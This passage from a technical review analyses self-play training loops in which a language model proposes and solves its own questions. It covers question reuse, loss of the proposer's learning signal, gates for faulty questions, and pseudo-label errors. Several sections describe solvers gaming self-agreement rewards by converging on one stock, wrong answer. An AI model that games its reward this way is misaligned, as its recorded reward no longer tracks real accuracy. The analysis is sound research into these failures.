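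Wasted slots can explain only part of the result. With an average pass rate of 0.9, most groups should be uniform, which would slow learning. But uniform groups do not make a solver worse, so a real fall in the scores would have to come from the remaining updates. The fall could also be due to chance, since a score based on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points and this is again a single run.

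Lu and colleagues saw another warning sign in the run that penalised the proposer for rejected questions. The proposer almost stopped producing valid questions, and the solver trained on a small pool that hardly changed. The solver's reward went up, which they call a misleading effect of overfitting. That is a reasonable reading, but the reward would also have risen if the solver had learned a general method from those questions. Distinguishing these explanations would require held-out scores, which they don't give for this run.

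### Experiments in which many repeats did little harm

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested repetition directly, on mathematics problems that people had collected and filtered. They held the total amount of training constant and varied how much of it consisted of repeats:

different questions × repeats per question = total

For each run, Tan and colleagues drew a random subset of the problems, sorted it from easy to hard, and went through it as many times as needed to reach the total. The solver wrote new attempts on each pass. They then measured its error rate on 500 held-out problems from the same collection. They found no significant loss with up to 25 repeats and clear overfitting with 100, in both base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models.

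Changing the number of repeats also changes the number of different questions. Each step used 512 questions, so a run of 100 steps, for example, would use 51,200, counting repeats. With 25 repeats, the solver would train on 2,048 different questions, each returning every fourth step, while with 100 repeats it would train on the same 512 at every step. The damage at 100 repeats could come from the repetition, from the smaller number of different questions, or from both.

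Baroian and Berger trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same 32 questions at every step, with 16 attempts at each question. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks matched or exceeded that of a model trained on the full set of 13,000 questions. If the run lasted 800 steps, like the baseline they used for other tests on this model, each question came up 800 times.

Baroian and Berger consider their tests on this model invalid. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had found in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5 models can improve even when the rewards are random, which did not happen with Llama or OLMo models. A model that improves whatever the reward will also seem to tolerate any amount of reuse. Baroian and Berger therefore used Llama and Qwen3 models for their main results. In those runs they allowed up to 15 reuses, and the scores rose faster at first but levelled off early, which they think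 may be due to overfitting.

In the most extreme case, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a single question and reported better accuracy, in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. Baroian and Berger suggest that such methods exploit the same peculiarity of Qwen2.5. One question can hardly teach much mathematics, so the training probably brings out abilities the model already had, such as setting out its work properly. Someone building a loop to teach new skills can't rely on the same effect.

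The experiment by Tan and colleagues also used Qwen2.5. They confirmed some of their other findings on Llama 3 models, but not the one about repetition. Their models did overfit at 100 repeats, so their results depended at least partly on the training questions. Even so, if the models also improved for reasons unrelated to those questions, 25 repeats would look safer than they are. Repeating the experiment on a Llama or OLMo model would test this.

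### Why there is no single safe number

The limit of 25 may not apply to Search Self-play, because a search question is easier to memorise than a mathematics problem. Its answer is often a name that the solver can attach to one or two words in the question, while most mathematics problems require several steps of working even for a solver that has seen them before. If the limit did apply, too many repeats would be an unlikely explanation for the poor result of unlimited reuse. The average question came back only about three times, and by the rough counts only a few dozen of the earliest could have come back more than 100 times.

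The effect of a given number of repeats depends on the size of the pool. Yu and colleagues trained a model with an n-gram memory for three passes on each of several datasets, the largest about 160 times the size of the smallest. The gap at the end was more than ten times smaller with the largest dataset. Some of that difference comes from the memory, which has less room for each phrase when the dataset contains more phrases. In a loop, a larger pool should help because a shortcut that works on one question fails on more of the others.

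Limits for stored answers and limits for stored questions are also not interchangeable, because four passes over fixed text train the solver differently from 25 rounds of new attempts at the same questions. A loop that replays old rollouts falls between the two. It rewards the same wording again, as supervised training does, but it also makes failed attempts less likely. Other training settings matter too. Lu and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both penalise the solver for moving away from its starting model, but Lu and colleagues weight the penalty ten times as heavily, which may allow their solver more repeats before it drifts too far.

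The limit on repeats also depends on how many reference answers are correct. Repeating a problem with a correct answer soon has little further effect, because the solver can earn its reward through sound reasoning, but even a few repeats with a wrong answer teach it something false. Tan and colleagues used carefully filtered problems, so 25 repeats is better treated as optimistic than as safe for a loop that writes and checks its own questions.

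## How the proposer loses its learning signal

A proposer stops learning when all its questions receive about the same reward, which can happen with or without old questions in the batch. Lu and colleagues say that unlimited reuse not only causes overfitting but also lowers the proposer's reward as the solver masters old questions. However, a low reward does not by itself stop the proposer from learning.

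### Why equal rewards teach nothing

Under REINFORCE, the expected update to the proposer is

g = Σ π(q) R(q) ∇ log π(q)

The sum covers every question q that the proposer could write, π(q) is the probability that it writes q, R(q) is the reward, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. Since π(q) ∇ log π(q) equals ∇π(q), a reward of c for every question gives

g = c Σ ∇π(q) = c ∇ Σ π(q) = c ∇1 = 0

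The proposer's probabilities over questions always sum to 1, so training can make one question more likely only by making others less likely. If every question earns the same reward, the updates cancel out on average, whether that reward is 0.9 or 0.02. In a single batch they cancel only roughly, so a constant reward of 0.9 still adds noise, while a constant reward of 0 changes nothing.

Some loops also penalise the proposer for moving away from its starting distribution π₀. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, use a standard result to show where such training would ideally end up:

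π*(q) = π₀(q) exp(R(q) / β) / Z

Here β is the weight of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If every reward is the same, the reward term cancels and the proposer keeps its starting policy. If two questions have pass rates of 0.4 and 0.6, their rewards under the plain rule differ by 0.2, and with a β of 0.1 training multiplies the odds of proposing the harder question over the easier one by 7.4. With pass rates of 0.96 and 0.98, it multiplies those odds by only 1.2.

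Low rewards therefore matter indirectly. A reward of 1 − p cannot fall below zero, so when the average is close to zero there is little room for questions to differ. With five rollouts per question:

| True pass rate | Average proposer reward | Typical chance error in one question's reward | Chance of a uniform group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 59% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 90% |

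At a pass rate of 0.98, about nine questions in ten get a reward of exactly 0. Nearly all the rest get 0.2, and which ones do is largely luck. Suppose the proposer writes two kinds of question, with true pass rates of 0.4 and 0.6. The expected difference in their average rewards is as large as its standard error after two or three questions of each kind. If the true pass rates are 0.96 and 0.98, reaching that point takes about 29 questions of each kind.

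The reward gap between valid and invalid questions also shrinks. In the main Search Self-play runs, an invalid question earns 0, so training strongly favours valid questions when they earn 0.5. If valid questions earn only 0.02, training barely favours them.

### When the solver masters old questions

The published account of Search Self-play does not make clear whether old questions update the proposer. If they do, they dilute the signal from new questions and could also train the proposer to write questions with wrong reference answers. The questions that the solver still fails after many repeats are likely to include such questions, and the plain rule rewards the proposer most for questions that the solver fails. The cancellation above works only for questions that the current proposer wrote, so an equal positive reward for old questions would pull the proposer back towards what it used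 to write.

If old questions are used to update only the solver, they can still affect the proposer by raising the solver's pass rate on new questions. The proposer then has to find harder questions while its rewards still differ. It seems to have managed this with regular resets. In Lu and colleagues' full run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the solver's reward rose at first and later dipped slightly, which they attribute to harder questions.

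### A solver that always gives the same answer

Pass rates can also move to 0 or 1 because the solver stops varying its answers. For example, two solvers can both average 50% accuracy while one has a pass rate of 0.5 on every question and the other always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. Each group of answers that the second solver generates for a question is either all correct or all wrong.

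*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a loop that proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The loop started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and a fixed set of 3,323 target problems. In each round, the proposer wrote a simpler, related theorem for every target not yet solved, and the solver made eight attempts at each target and each new theorem.

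The proposer received no reward for a theorem that the solver never proved, or whose solve rate p was in the top 30 percent of its batch. For any other theorem, the reward was (1 − p) multiplied by a quality score from a third role, called the Guide.

Bailey and colleagues compared two ways of training the solver. One was CISPO, a method related to GRPO that also compares each attempt with others on the same problem. The other was a version of REINFORCE that trains only on correct proofs of problems that the solver proves at most half the time.

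With CISPO, the solver's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible outputs, fell rapidly. Solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the proposer received almost no reward and did not learn. According to a fitted curve, the loop would eventually solve essentially the same share of targets as CISPO without a proposer. With the REINFORCE version, entropy stayed stable, solve rates remained spread out and the proposer learned.

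The two methods differ in more than their effect on entropy. CISPO also learns from failed proofs, and Bailey and colleagues trained it at a third of the other method's learning rate, which worked best of the rates they tried for it. They expect CISPO could work with an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lu and colleagues use such a penalty, as do Pu and colleagues, so their solvers may be less prone to this failure.

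Repetition alone doesn't explain the rapid loss of entropy either, because both solvers worked on the same 3,323 targets in every round and only one lost entropy so quickly.

When every question's pass rate is 0 or 1, a reward rule that assigns zero at both extremes gives all questions the same reward, so the proposer has no learning signal. The plain rule still gives the proposer a strong signal, but that signal favours questions the solver never answers correctly.

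### A proposer that settles early

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) studied R-Zero, a loop for mathematics that trains the proposer and solver as separate models. The solver answers each question ten times, and *a* is the share of answers that match the most common one. The proposer's reward is the smaller of *a* and 1 − *a* if *a* is between 0.3 and 0.7, and zero otherwise, minus a penalty for near-duplicates in the same batch.

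Over five iterations with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B base models, nearly all of the change in the proposer's questions came between the first and second iterations. After that, their difficulty and variety barely changed. Between those two iterations, average agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the 4B models and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the 8B models. Part of the rise may be because the solver improved and the proposer failed to keep up.

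By the last iteration, only 11.8 percent of the 4B proposer's questions and 6.4 percent of the 8B proposer's were in the range that earns a reward. R-Zero compares questions in groups of four. If the questions in a group were independent, all four would fall outside the range about 60 percent of the time at 4B and 77 percent at 8B, and their rewards would then differ only through the penalty for duplicates. Two measures of repeated wording and novelty stayed flat throughout, so they did not reveal the problem.

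Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random part of the proposer's vocabulary and draws a new selection for every batch. The proposer can work around a missing word but cannot rely on one fixed template. Dineen and colleagues report the solver's average accuracy on six mathematics tests, from three runs:

| Setting | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| R-Zero | 38.3 | 39.4 |
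| R-Zero with 15% of the vocabulary blocked | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| R-Zero with 25% of the vocabulary blocked | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The 8B model gained 4.4 points, but about 70 percent of that gain came from two short competition tests, AMC and AIME 2025, where scores vary a lot between runs. The 4B model gained one point with the lighter setting and lost 1.8 with the heavier one. With a quarter of the vocabulary blocked, the share of questions in the rewarded range rose to 15.3 percent for the 4B model and 17.6 percent for the 8B model.

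A separate experiment gives better evidence that the questions themselves had improved. Dineen and colleagues took the last set of questions from the 8B runs, kept those whose answers another model confirmed, and trained a new 4B model on them. It averaged 41.3 across seven tests when trained on the questions from vocabulary dropout and 38.2 when trained on those from plain R-Zero.

A proposer can also settle on questions that are suitably difficult but useless. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, their proposer wrote far more theorems that the solver could learn from, but the solver solved fewer targets. More than 80 percent of the proposer's theorems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10 percent of the targets, and the theorems' conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Rewards still differed between these theorems, but no longer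 had much to do with how useful a theorem was.

### When almost no new question qualifies

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict what short Python programs print. The same model proposed and solved the tasks, starting from a pool of 32 examples. At each step, it received eight prompts in each role and generated 16 outputs per prompt. The pool held up to 16,384 tasks and dropped the oldest when full.

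In the run that rewarded both roles according to the programs' true outputs, accuracy on held-out tasks of the same kind rose from about 0.14 to 0.71. The solver learned quickly until about step 160, while the proposer was still adding new tasks. The solver then improved more slowly, mostly from replayed tasks, until about step 440, when it stagnated.

In a companion run with a different reward, fewer than 1 percent of proposals qualified for the pool late in training. This figure may not match the three phases exactly. At 0.7 percent, 128 proposals per step would add about one task to the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute the low share to the difficulty limits rather than the check for valid programs, because letting some invalid programs through barely changed it.

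Stagnation reportedly set in once replay was exhausted. This could mean that the tasks lacked variety or that the solver had memorised their answers. The solver filled 2,240 slots between steps 160 and 440. If the pool held 1,000 tasks at that point, each would have come back about twice, and a lack of variety would be the more likely cause. If it held only 50, each would have come back about 45 times, which would make memorisation more plausible.

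### The run that penalised invalid questions

In one run of Search Self-play, Lu and colleagues trained the proposer with REINFORCE, gave it −0.1 instead of 0 for each invalid question, and allowed unlimited reuse of questions. The proposer stopped working, and as a result the solver trained on the same few questions.

As the share of valid questions fell towards zero, the proposer's entropy rose steadily. Lu and colleagues describe a "death spiral" in which the penalty drove the proposer away from its current behaviour, making its output more random and even less likely to be valid.

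This result is surprising given the equations above, because adding 0.1 to every reward does not change the average update. A penalty of 0.1 for invalid questions is therefore equivalent to a bonus of 0.1 for valid ones, which ought to help. The harm probably came from noise in individual batches. An invalid question that earns 0 does not change the weights, but one that earns −0.1 pushes the model away from what it just wrote without making any particular alternative more likely.

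Early in training, when almost no proposals were valid, the noise from invalid proposals could have been stronger than the signal from valid ones. As a rough calculation, suppose 1 percent of 256 proposals are valid and earn 0.5 each, and each proposal pushes the weights with a strength equal to the size of its reward. The valid proposals then contribute a total of at most about 1.3. The other 253 push in random directions with a strength of about 0.1 each, which adds up to about 0.1 × √253, or 1.6.

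The published update for the proposer does not subtract an average reward. If noise caused the damage, subtracting the batch average should prevent most of it, because an invalid question would again have almost no effect on the update. A run with that one change would test this.

Once new questions ran out, nearly all 256 slots went to questions from a pool that had stopped growing. If the pool held 100 questions, the solver would train on each about 2.6 times per step and reach 100 repeats in about 40 steps. Tan and colleagues saw clear overfitting on mathematics problems at that level of repetition. Anyone watching only the solver's reward would have missed all this, because the reward was rising.

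### Stagnation that reuse causes, and stagnation that it hides

Reuse probably did not start that collapse. The unlimited-reuse run without the penalty roughly doubled its model's average score, which would have been difficult if its proposer had failed in the same way. But reuse did hide it. Dummy padding would have left nearly every slot visibly empty, and a reset every 10 steps would soon have left the pool empty.

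Much of the other evidence also concerns stagnation that begins without reusing old questions. R-Zero generates new questions in every iteration, and its proposer still settles after the first iteration. In Pu and colleagues' run, replay kept the solver improving for about 280 steps after the supply of new tasks had slowed. The pool of old tasks thus made up for a weak proposer and delayed when anyone would notice the weakness.

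Reusing old questions can cause the proposer to lose its learning signal if training also updates the proposer on them, or if the extra practice lets the solver master a type of question before the proposer can move on to another. Both are plausible in Search Self-play, but there is no direct evidence for either.

The two cases need different treatment. Emptying the pool should restore the signal if old questions were obscuring it. But if the proposer has settled on a few templates, emptying the pool only removes the older and possibly more varied questions, and the solver then trains only on questions built from those templates.

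### Changing the proposer's reward

Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, designed a reward that falls off gradually. Their loop teaches models to call software tools by choosing a function and filling in its arguments. The solver attempts each task eight times. The proposer earns the full difficulty reward of 1 for a pass rate between 0.25 and 0.75, and less the further the pass rate is outside that band:

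R = exp(−d² / 2σ²), with σ = 0.12

where d is the distance to the nearest edge of the band. A task that the solver never gets right earns 0. The table compares this with the rules described earlier and with a band that has sharp edges:

| Correct out of 8 | Plain rule | Zero at both ends | Sharp band | Smooth band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
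| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

With the smooth band, the proposer's rewards for a task the solver gets right seven times and one it always gets right differ by 0.47. The difference is 0.125 under the plain rule and zero when the band has sharp edges. The larger difference gives a proposer whose tasks have become too easy a clearer signal to propose harder ones.

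Acikgoz and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and measured an average accuracy of 47.8 when the difficulty reward used a smooth band, 44.1 when the band had sharp edges, and 43.5 without a difficulty reward. Using one model for both roles instead of two cut accuracy much more, to 30.4. They think the two roles' updates interfered with each other. Changing the reward formula would not fix such interference, though it may not occur in every system, since Search Self-play improves with a single model.

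The smooth band did not prevent the smaller models from plateauing, either. They peaked at around the third of five iterations and then levelled off or got slightly worse, while the 3B model was still improving at the end.

Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLMM*, applied a similar idea to questions about images, with no reference answers. The solver answers each question five times, and H measures how much its answers vary, from 0 when all five agree to about 1.6 when they all differ. The proposer's reward is

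R = exp(−(H − 0.9)² / (2 × 0.35²))

The proposer earns about 0.04 when all five answers match, 0.52 when they split four to one, 0.81 when they split three to two, and 0.13 when all five differ. The solver's reward rises gradually with the share of answers that agree.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 65.3 across eight tests before training, 65.0 after training with an all-or-nothing majority-vote reward, and 66.6 with the gradual one. The gain is small, and because Thawakar and colleagues changed both roles' rewards together, it is little evidence of what the proposer's reward does on its own.

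A continuous reward cannot restore the proposer's learning signal when the solver answers everything correctly. Every question would then receive a reward of 0.04 in EvoLMM, and every task would receive 0.11 in Tool-R0. Any reward based only on the pass rate is the same for questions with equal pass rates, so reshaping it helps only while pass rates still differ.

More rollouts can reveal small differences in pass rate. At a true pass rate of 0.98, increasing the number of rollouts from 5 to 50 would reduce the share of uniform groups from 90 to 36 percent, but it would take ten times the computation. Bailey and colleagues instead rescale the rewards in each batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. This requires no extra rollouts, but it enlarges chance differences as much as real ones.

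Another option is to compare several questions written for the same answer. When Lu and colleagues did this with GRPO in the slower test described earlier, the average score rose from 49.5 to 50.9, but a difference of 1.4 points between two runs could be due to chance.

The Guide adds information that pass rates lack, because it can score two equally difficult theorems differently. With the Guide, Bailey and colleagues expect their loop to eventually solve 67.1 percent of targets, compared with 65.5 percent without it. This 1.6-point gain is modest, since they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. They also had to refine the Guide's instructions by hand after reviewing flawed theorems from a long test run.

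Deng and colleagues avoid the problem by not training the proposer at all. A frozen model writes 2,000 tasks per round and then suggests changes to them. The program keeps a change if it makes the solver less certain, and sometimes keeps one that doesn't. They compared this with R-Zero and with a frozen model whose tasks they filtered but did not revise, using the average accuracy on seven mathematics tests after three rounds:

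| Starting model | Frozen, no revision | R-Zero | Frozen, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 27.5 | 25.9 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.7 | 45.9 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.8 | 52.9 | 53.6 |

The method with revision took 52 to 61 percent less time than R-Zero. The differences in accuracy are small, but even without revision, a trained proposer did little better than a frozen one, as one would expect if R-Zero's proposer stops adapting after the first iteration.

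In other experiments, freezing the proposer hurt results. It lowered performance by 6.2 points for Acikgoz and colleagues. In Bailey and colleagues' work, the solver solved fewer targets because it soon mastered what a fixed proposer could write. Training the proposer is therefore worthwhile in some loops, but where the proposer settles early, revising and selecting a frozen model's questions looks more promising than adjusting the reward again.

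## Deciding what may enter the pool

Reuse makes it more important to screen questions before they enter the pool, because a question with a wrong reference answer rewards the solver for that answer every time it is reused. Faulty questions also take up a growing share of training, because the solver masters the sound questions and stops learning from them, but may never master a question that has no single right answer.

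Lu and colleagues give an example from Search Self-play. Starting from the answer "Otis Williams", the proposer wrote a question that in effect asked for a singer in the Temptations, a group that had many singers over the years. A solver can search well, name another member and earn no reward. It can earn the reward reliably only by memorising the stored answer.

Suppose 5 percent of a pool's questions are faulty in this way, and the solver matches their stored answers half the time. If it also gets sound questions right half the time, the faulty ones account for 5 percent of the groups that update it. Once its pass rate on sound questions reaches 0.98, only about 10 percent of their five-rollout groups still have mixed results and so update the solver. The faulty questions then account for about a third of the groups that update it.

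Faulty questions can also affect new ones when a loop shows the proposer old tasks as examples or rewards it more whenever the solver fails.

The resulting decline can look just like overfitting. But if the next questions contain the same kinds of error, limiting repeats or emptying the pool won't help for long, and the loop needs a better filter for new questions.

### Checking questions against documents

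Lu and colleagues tested their gate by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the step in which a model answers each question from the proposer's documents. They also varied the number of unrelated documents in that step. The table gives average scores on the three benchmarks that mostly ask for single facts and the four that combine several documents:

| Setting | Single facts | Several documents |
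|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No document check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check with no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with one | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Check with four | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check with seven | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the check, training raised the average over all seven benchmarks by only 0.7 points, compared with 8.0 in the main setup. Removing the check also lets more proposals through, so the program should have needed fewer old questions to fill its batches. Bad questions are therefore a more likely cause of the poor result than heavy reuse.

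Including unrelated documents in the check makes questions that are clear only alongside their source documents more likely to fail. For example, a proposer given five biographies can ask which person was born first. The checking model can answer from those five alone, but a solver searching the whole collection can't tell which five people the question refers to. Four unrelated documents gave the best scores, but scores don't rise or fall steadily with the number of documents, and the 2.6-point overall advantage over using none comes from one run of each.

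To save time, Lu and colleagues used a separate model for the check, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is more than four times the size of the model being trained. But the check only tests whether the documents lead to the stored answer. The Temptations question passed because the check does not test whether other answers also fit.

### Seven runs with and without a gate

Pu and colleagues asked whether a well-designed reward could make up for a missing gate. In their Python task, the solver's reward for each answer depended either on the program's true output or on self-agreement, the share of the group's 16 answers that matched that answer. The proposer's reward used a pass rate calculated from either the true output or the output the proposer claimed. With the gate on, a program entered the pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any response in a readable format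 could enter.

They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two integer inputs. Its programs always return a single integer, so they cannot have ambiguous outputs, and the model had not seen the language in its original training. The scores are accuracy on held-out problems:

| Gate | Proposer's pass rate based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Artificial language |
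|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Proposer's claim | Self-agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Self-agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Self-agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

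On Python, accuracy improved in every run with the gate and fell to almost zero in every run without it. In the artificial language, only the two ungated runs with a self-agreement reward collapsed. Ungated runs with a reward based on true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy, because the language rules out the ambiguous programs that a gate would remove.

The gains in the artificial language are small. The test had 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04, and a rise from 0.53 to 0.60 is weak evidence of learning. The Python differences are far too large for sampling error to explain.

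It is less clear why the ungated Python runs collapsed even when the solver's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues blame programs whose output depends on random ordering, the display of decimal numbers or side effects. Such programs would make the reward unreliable and could stop the solver learning, but they don't easily explain why it lost nearly all its initial ability. Perhaps many faulty programs had the same trivial reference output, and the solver learned to give it for every program.

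Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability under every reward they tested. They tested three of the four possible reward combinations, with one result for each, on a single 4-billion-parameter model. Their gate runs every program, so even the gated runs with a self-agreement reward relied on an outside check. They therefore show that a loop can leave true answers out of its reward if something reliable has already filtered its questions, but not that it can do without true answers altogether.

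### The self-agreement trap

Suppose a program prints 5, but nine of the solver's 16 answers are 3 and the other seven are 5. Each wrong answer agrees with nine of the 16, counting itself, so it gets a reward of 9/16, or 0.56. Each correct answer gets 7/16, or 0.44. Training therefore makes 3 more likely, and the next group will probably contain even more 3s. When all 16 answers are 3, each gets the maximum reward of 1, every advantage is zero, and no later update on that question corrects the solver.

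Pu and colleagues track this by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its self-agreement reward. In both ungated Python runs with that reward, the gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, so the solver agreed with itself almost completely and was almost always wrong.

The gate probably prevents this because it keeps programs with one definite output. Correct predictions for such a program are all the same and wrong ones tend to differ, so the most common answer is often right. When a program's output is unclear, correct predictions don't match as reliably, and a stock answer is more likely to be the most common.

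Rewarding the proposer accurately did not help in Python, where the ungated run that scored the proposer with true outputs collapsed faster than the one that used the proposer's claims. Pu and colleagues suggest that an accurately rewarded proposer writes cleaner programs, and that the solver reaches agreement on these sooner. But the evidence is one pair of runs, and in the artificial language the run with the accurately rewarded proposer ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18.

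### How many errors a gate can let through

Real gates are imperfect, so Pu and colleagues also tested a gate that let each faulty program through with a fixed probability. They tried seven probabilities from 0 to 100 percent, using self-agreement for the solver and the proposer's own claims for the proposer.

At a leak rate of 5 percent, the gap between reward and true accuracy on the training questions rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but held-out accuracy on the same kind of task hardly changed, falling from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20 percent, but collapsed to 0.004 at 40 percent. The training gap therefore widened at a much lower leak rate than the one at which held-out accuracy collapsed.

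A broader average over several kinds of task hid the collapse. At a 40 percent leak the average was 0.329, slightly above the untrained model's 0.313, and it fell below that only at 70 percent. With the strict gate it reached 0.619, so the loss at 40 percent was clear only in comparison with a good run.

These rates don't translate directly into a tolerable share of bad questions. If a fraction v of proposals is valid and the leak rate is ε, the faulty share of newly admitted questions is

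ε(1 − v) / (v + ε(1 − v))

If a gate admits every valid proposal and 5 percent of invalid ones, about 5 percent of admitted proposals are faulty when half of all proposals are valid, and about 31 percent when only one in ten is valid. If the gate admits 40 percent of invalid proposals, those shares rise to about 29 and 78 percent. A gate that is safe for a good proposer may therefore be unsafe early in training, when most proposals are bad.

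Loops that use true answers in the reward may tolerate more errors. Pu and colleagues cite Plesner and colleagues (2026), who trained on a fixed set of tasks and kept most of the benefit with up to 15 percent of the correctness labels wrong. In a self-improving loop, the tolerable error rate is probably lower, because wrong labels can also influence what the proposer writes next.

### Long runs without an outside checker

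In many subjects, answers can't be checked the way a program can be checked by running it. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, studied training in which a model's own majority vote is the only check on its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on existing mathematics problems without the reference answers. The model answered each problem 32 times, and an answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 otherwise.

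On DAPO, a collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy on held-out competition problems at first rose about as fast as in a run with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the run with true answers continued to improve. The model's reward jumped when its accuracy collapsed. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

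At 16 problems per step, the peak came after at most 9,600 problems, not much more than half the collection, so repetition can hardly have caused the collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained repeatedly on only the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, accuracy levelled off without collapsing. They think the model soon began giving the same answer every time to each of the 30 and stopped receiving updates, whereas a large collection keeps rewarding it for becoming more consistent. If so, fresh questions, which normally reduce overfitting, can make this failure worse.

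Two changes prevented or delayed the collapse. One was to take all the majority votes from the untrained model and keep those labels fixed, which gave similar accuracy and stable training. The fixed labels also contained errors, but the solver could not change them to increase its reward. The other was to train on the easiest third of the problems for the model, which worked even when Shafayat and colleagues selected them only by how often the model's answers agreed. A loop that writes its own questions could use a similar approach to the first by having an older version of the solver label them.

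### Pseudo-labels that get worse each round

Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, measured the quality of pseudo-labels in a loop that writes its own mathematics questions. Their method, DiagEvo, uses a second model to compare the solver's failed attempts with attempts that match the majority answer. It records the likely causes of failure, and the proposer then writes new questions about these causes. They also ran the loop with "free exploration", in which the proposer does not get this guidance.

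The solver answers each new question 12 times. A simple filter keeps the question if between 25 and 75 percent of the answers agree on the most common one. The full DiagEvo filter also requires that answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. A split of six, five and one passes the simple filter but fails the full one, while six, three and three passes both.

After every round, Wei and colleagues compared the majority answers to 200 of the proposer's questions with answers that people had checked. With free exploration and the simple filter, the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 83 percent in the first round to 65 percent in the fifth. On the same fifth-round questions, the solver from the guided loop got 72 percent right, or 75 percent if it had also trained with the full filter.

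At least part of the 18-point fall happened because the questions became harder between rounds, not because the solver got worse. The test also included all 200 questions, including any that the filter would have removed, so the labels used in training may have been better. Even so, when a loop writes harder questions, its labels become less reliable as it moves towards the questions it most needs to learn from.

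Test accuracy also peaked early. With free exploration and the full filter, the average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 63.4 before training to 69.5 in the third round, then fell to 68.0 by the seventh. DiagEvo peaked at 72.3 in the fifth round, then fell to 71.4. Both loops wrote new questions each round, so a growing pool of old ones does not explain the decline. Free exploration's questions also grew longer, from an average of 46 words at the start to 169 by the end.

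The full filter helps with close votes, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it does nothing about an error that most of the solver's answers share.

### Errors that the proposer and solver share

In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found such shared errors building up in Dr. Zero, a training loop for search agents. The proposer reads a document and writes a question and an answer, and the answer serves as the pseudo-label. The solver then makes five attempts at the question. If k of them match the pseudo-label, the proposer's reward is (5 − k)/4, except that it is zero when k is 0 or 5.

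This rule protects against wrong labels only while the solver doesn't make the same mistake. If all five of the solver's attempts give the true answer, none matches the wrong label and the proposer earns nothing. But if the solver has learned the error from earlier training on the same document, one attempt may repeat it, and the proposer then earns the maximum reward of 1.

To measure this, Chen and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model from OpenAI, check saved questions and answers against the source documents after training. It could reach a verdict on about 86 percent of them. False agreement, where an attempt matches a label and both are wrong, rose from under 0.5 percent in the first round to 6.1 percent in the third for Qwen3.5-4B and 8.8 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. It inflates the reward that the loop records:

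recorded agreement = true accuracy − correct attempts marked wrong + false agreement

For the 9B model in round three, this gives 68.9 − 2.5 + 8.8 = 75.2 percent.

The first of the two remedies they tried is a stricter gate. The model answers each question three times with the source document and three times without it, and the question enters training only if the two majority answers match. The matching answer then replaces the proposer's label.

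The second, cross-fitted scoring, changes who marks the questions. It divides the documents into two groups and trains an extra solver on questions from each. The solver trained on one group then scores the proposer's questions about the other, so it has never trained on labels from the document in question. The main solver still trains on everything. The table shows the results after three rounds, with the test average taken over the same seven benchmarks that Lu and colleagues used:

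| Method | False agreement, 4B / 9B (%) | Test average, 4B / 9B | GPU-hours reserved, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 6.1 / 8.8 | 40.0 / 42.8 | 379 |
| Six-answer gate | 5.7 / 7.2 | 40.7 / 43.6 | 719 |
| Cross-fitted scoring | 3.0 / 3.7 | 48.8 / 51.2 | 650 |
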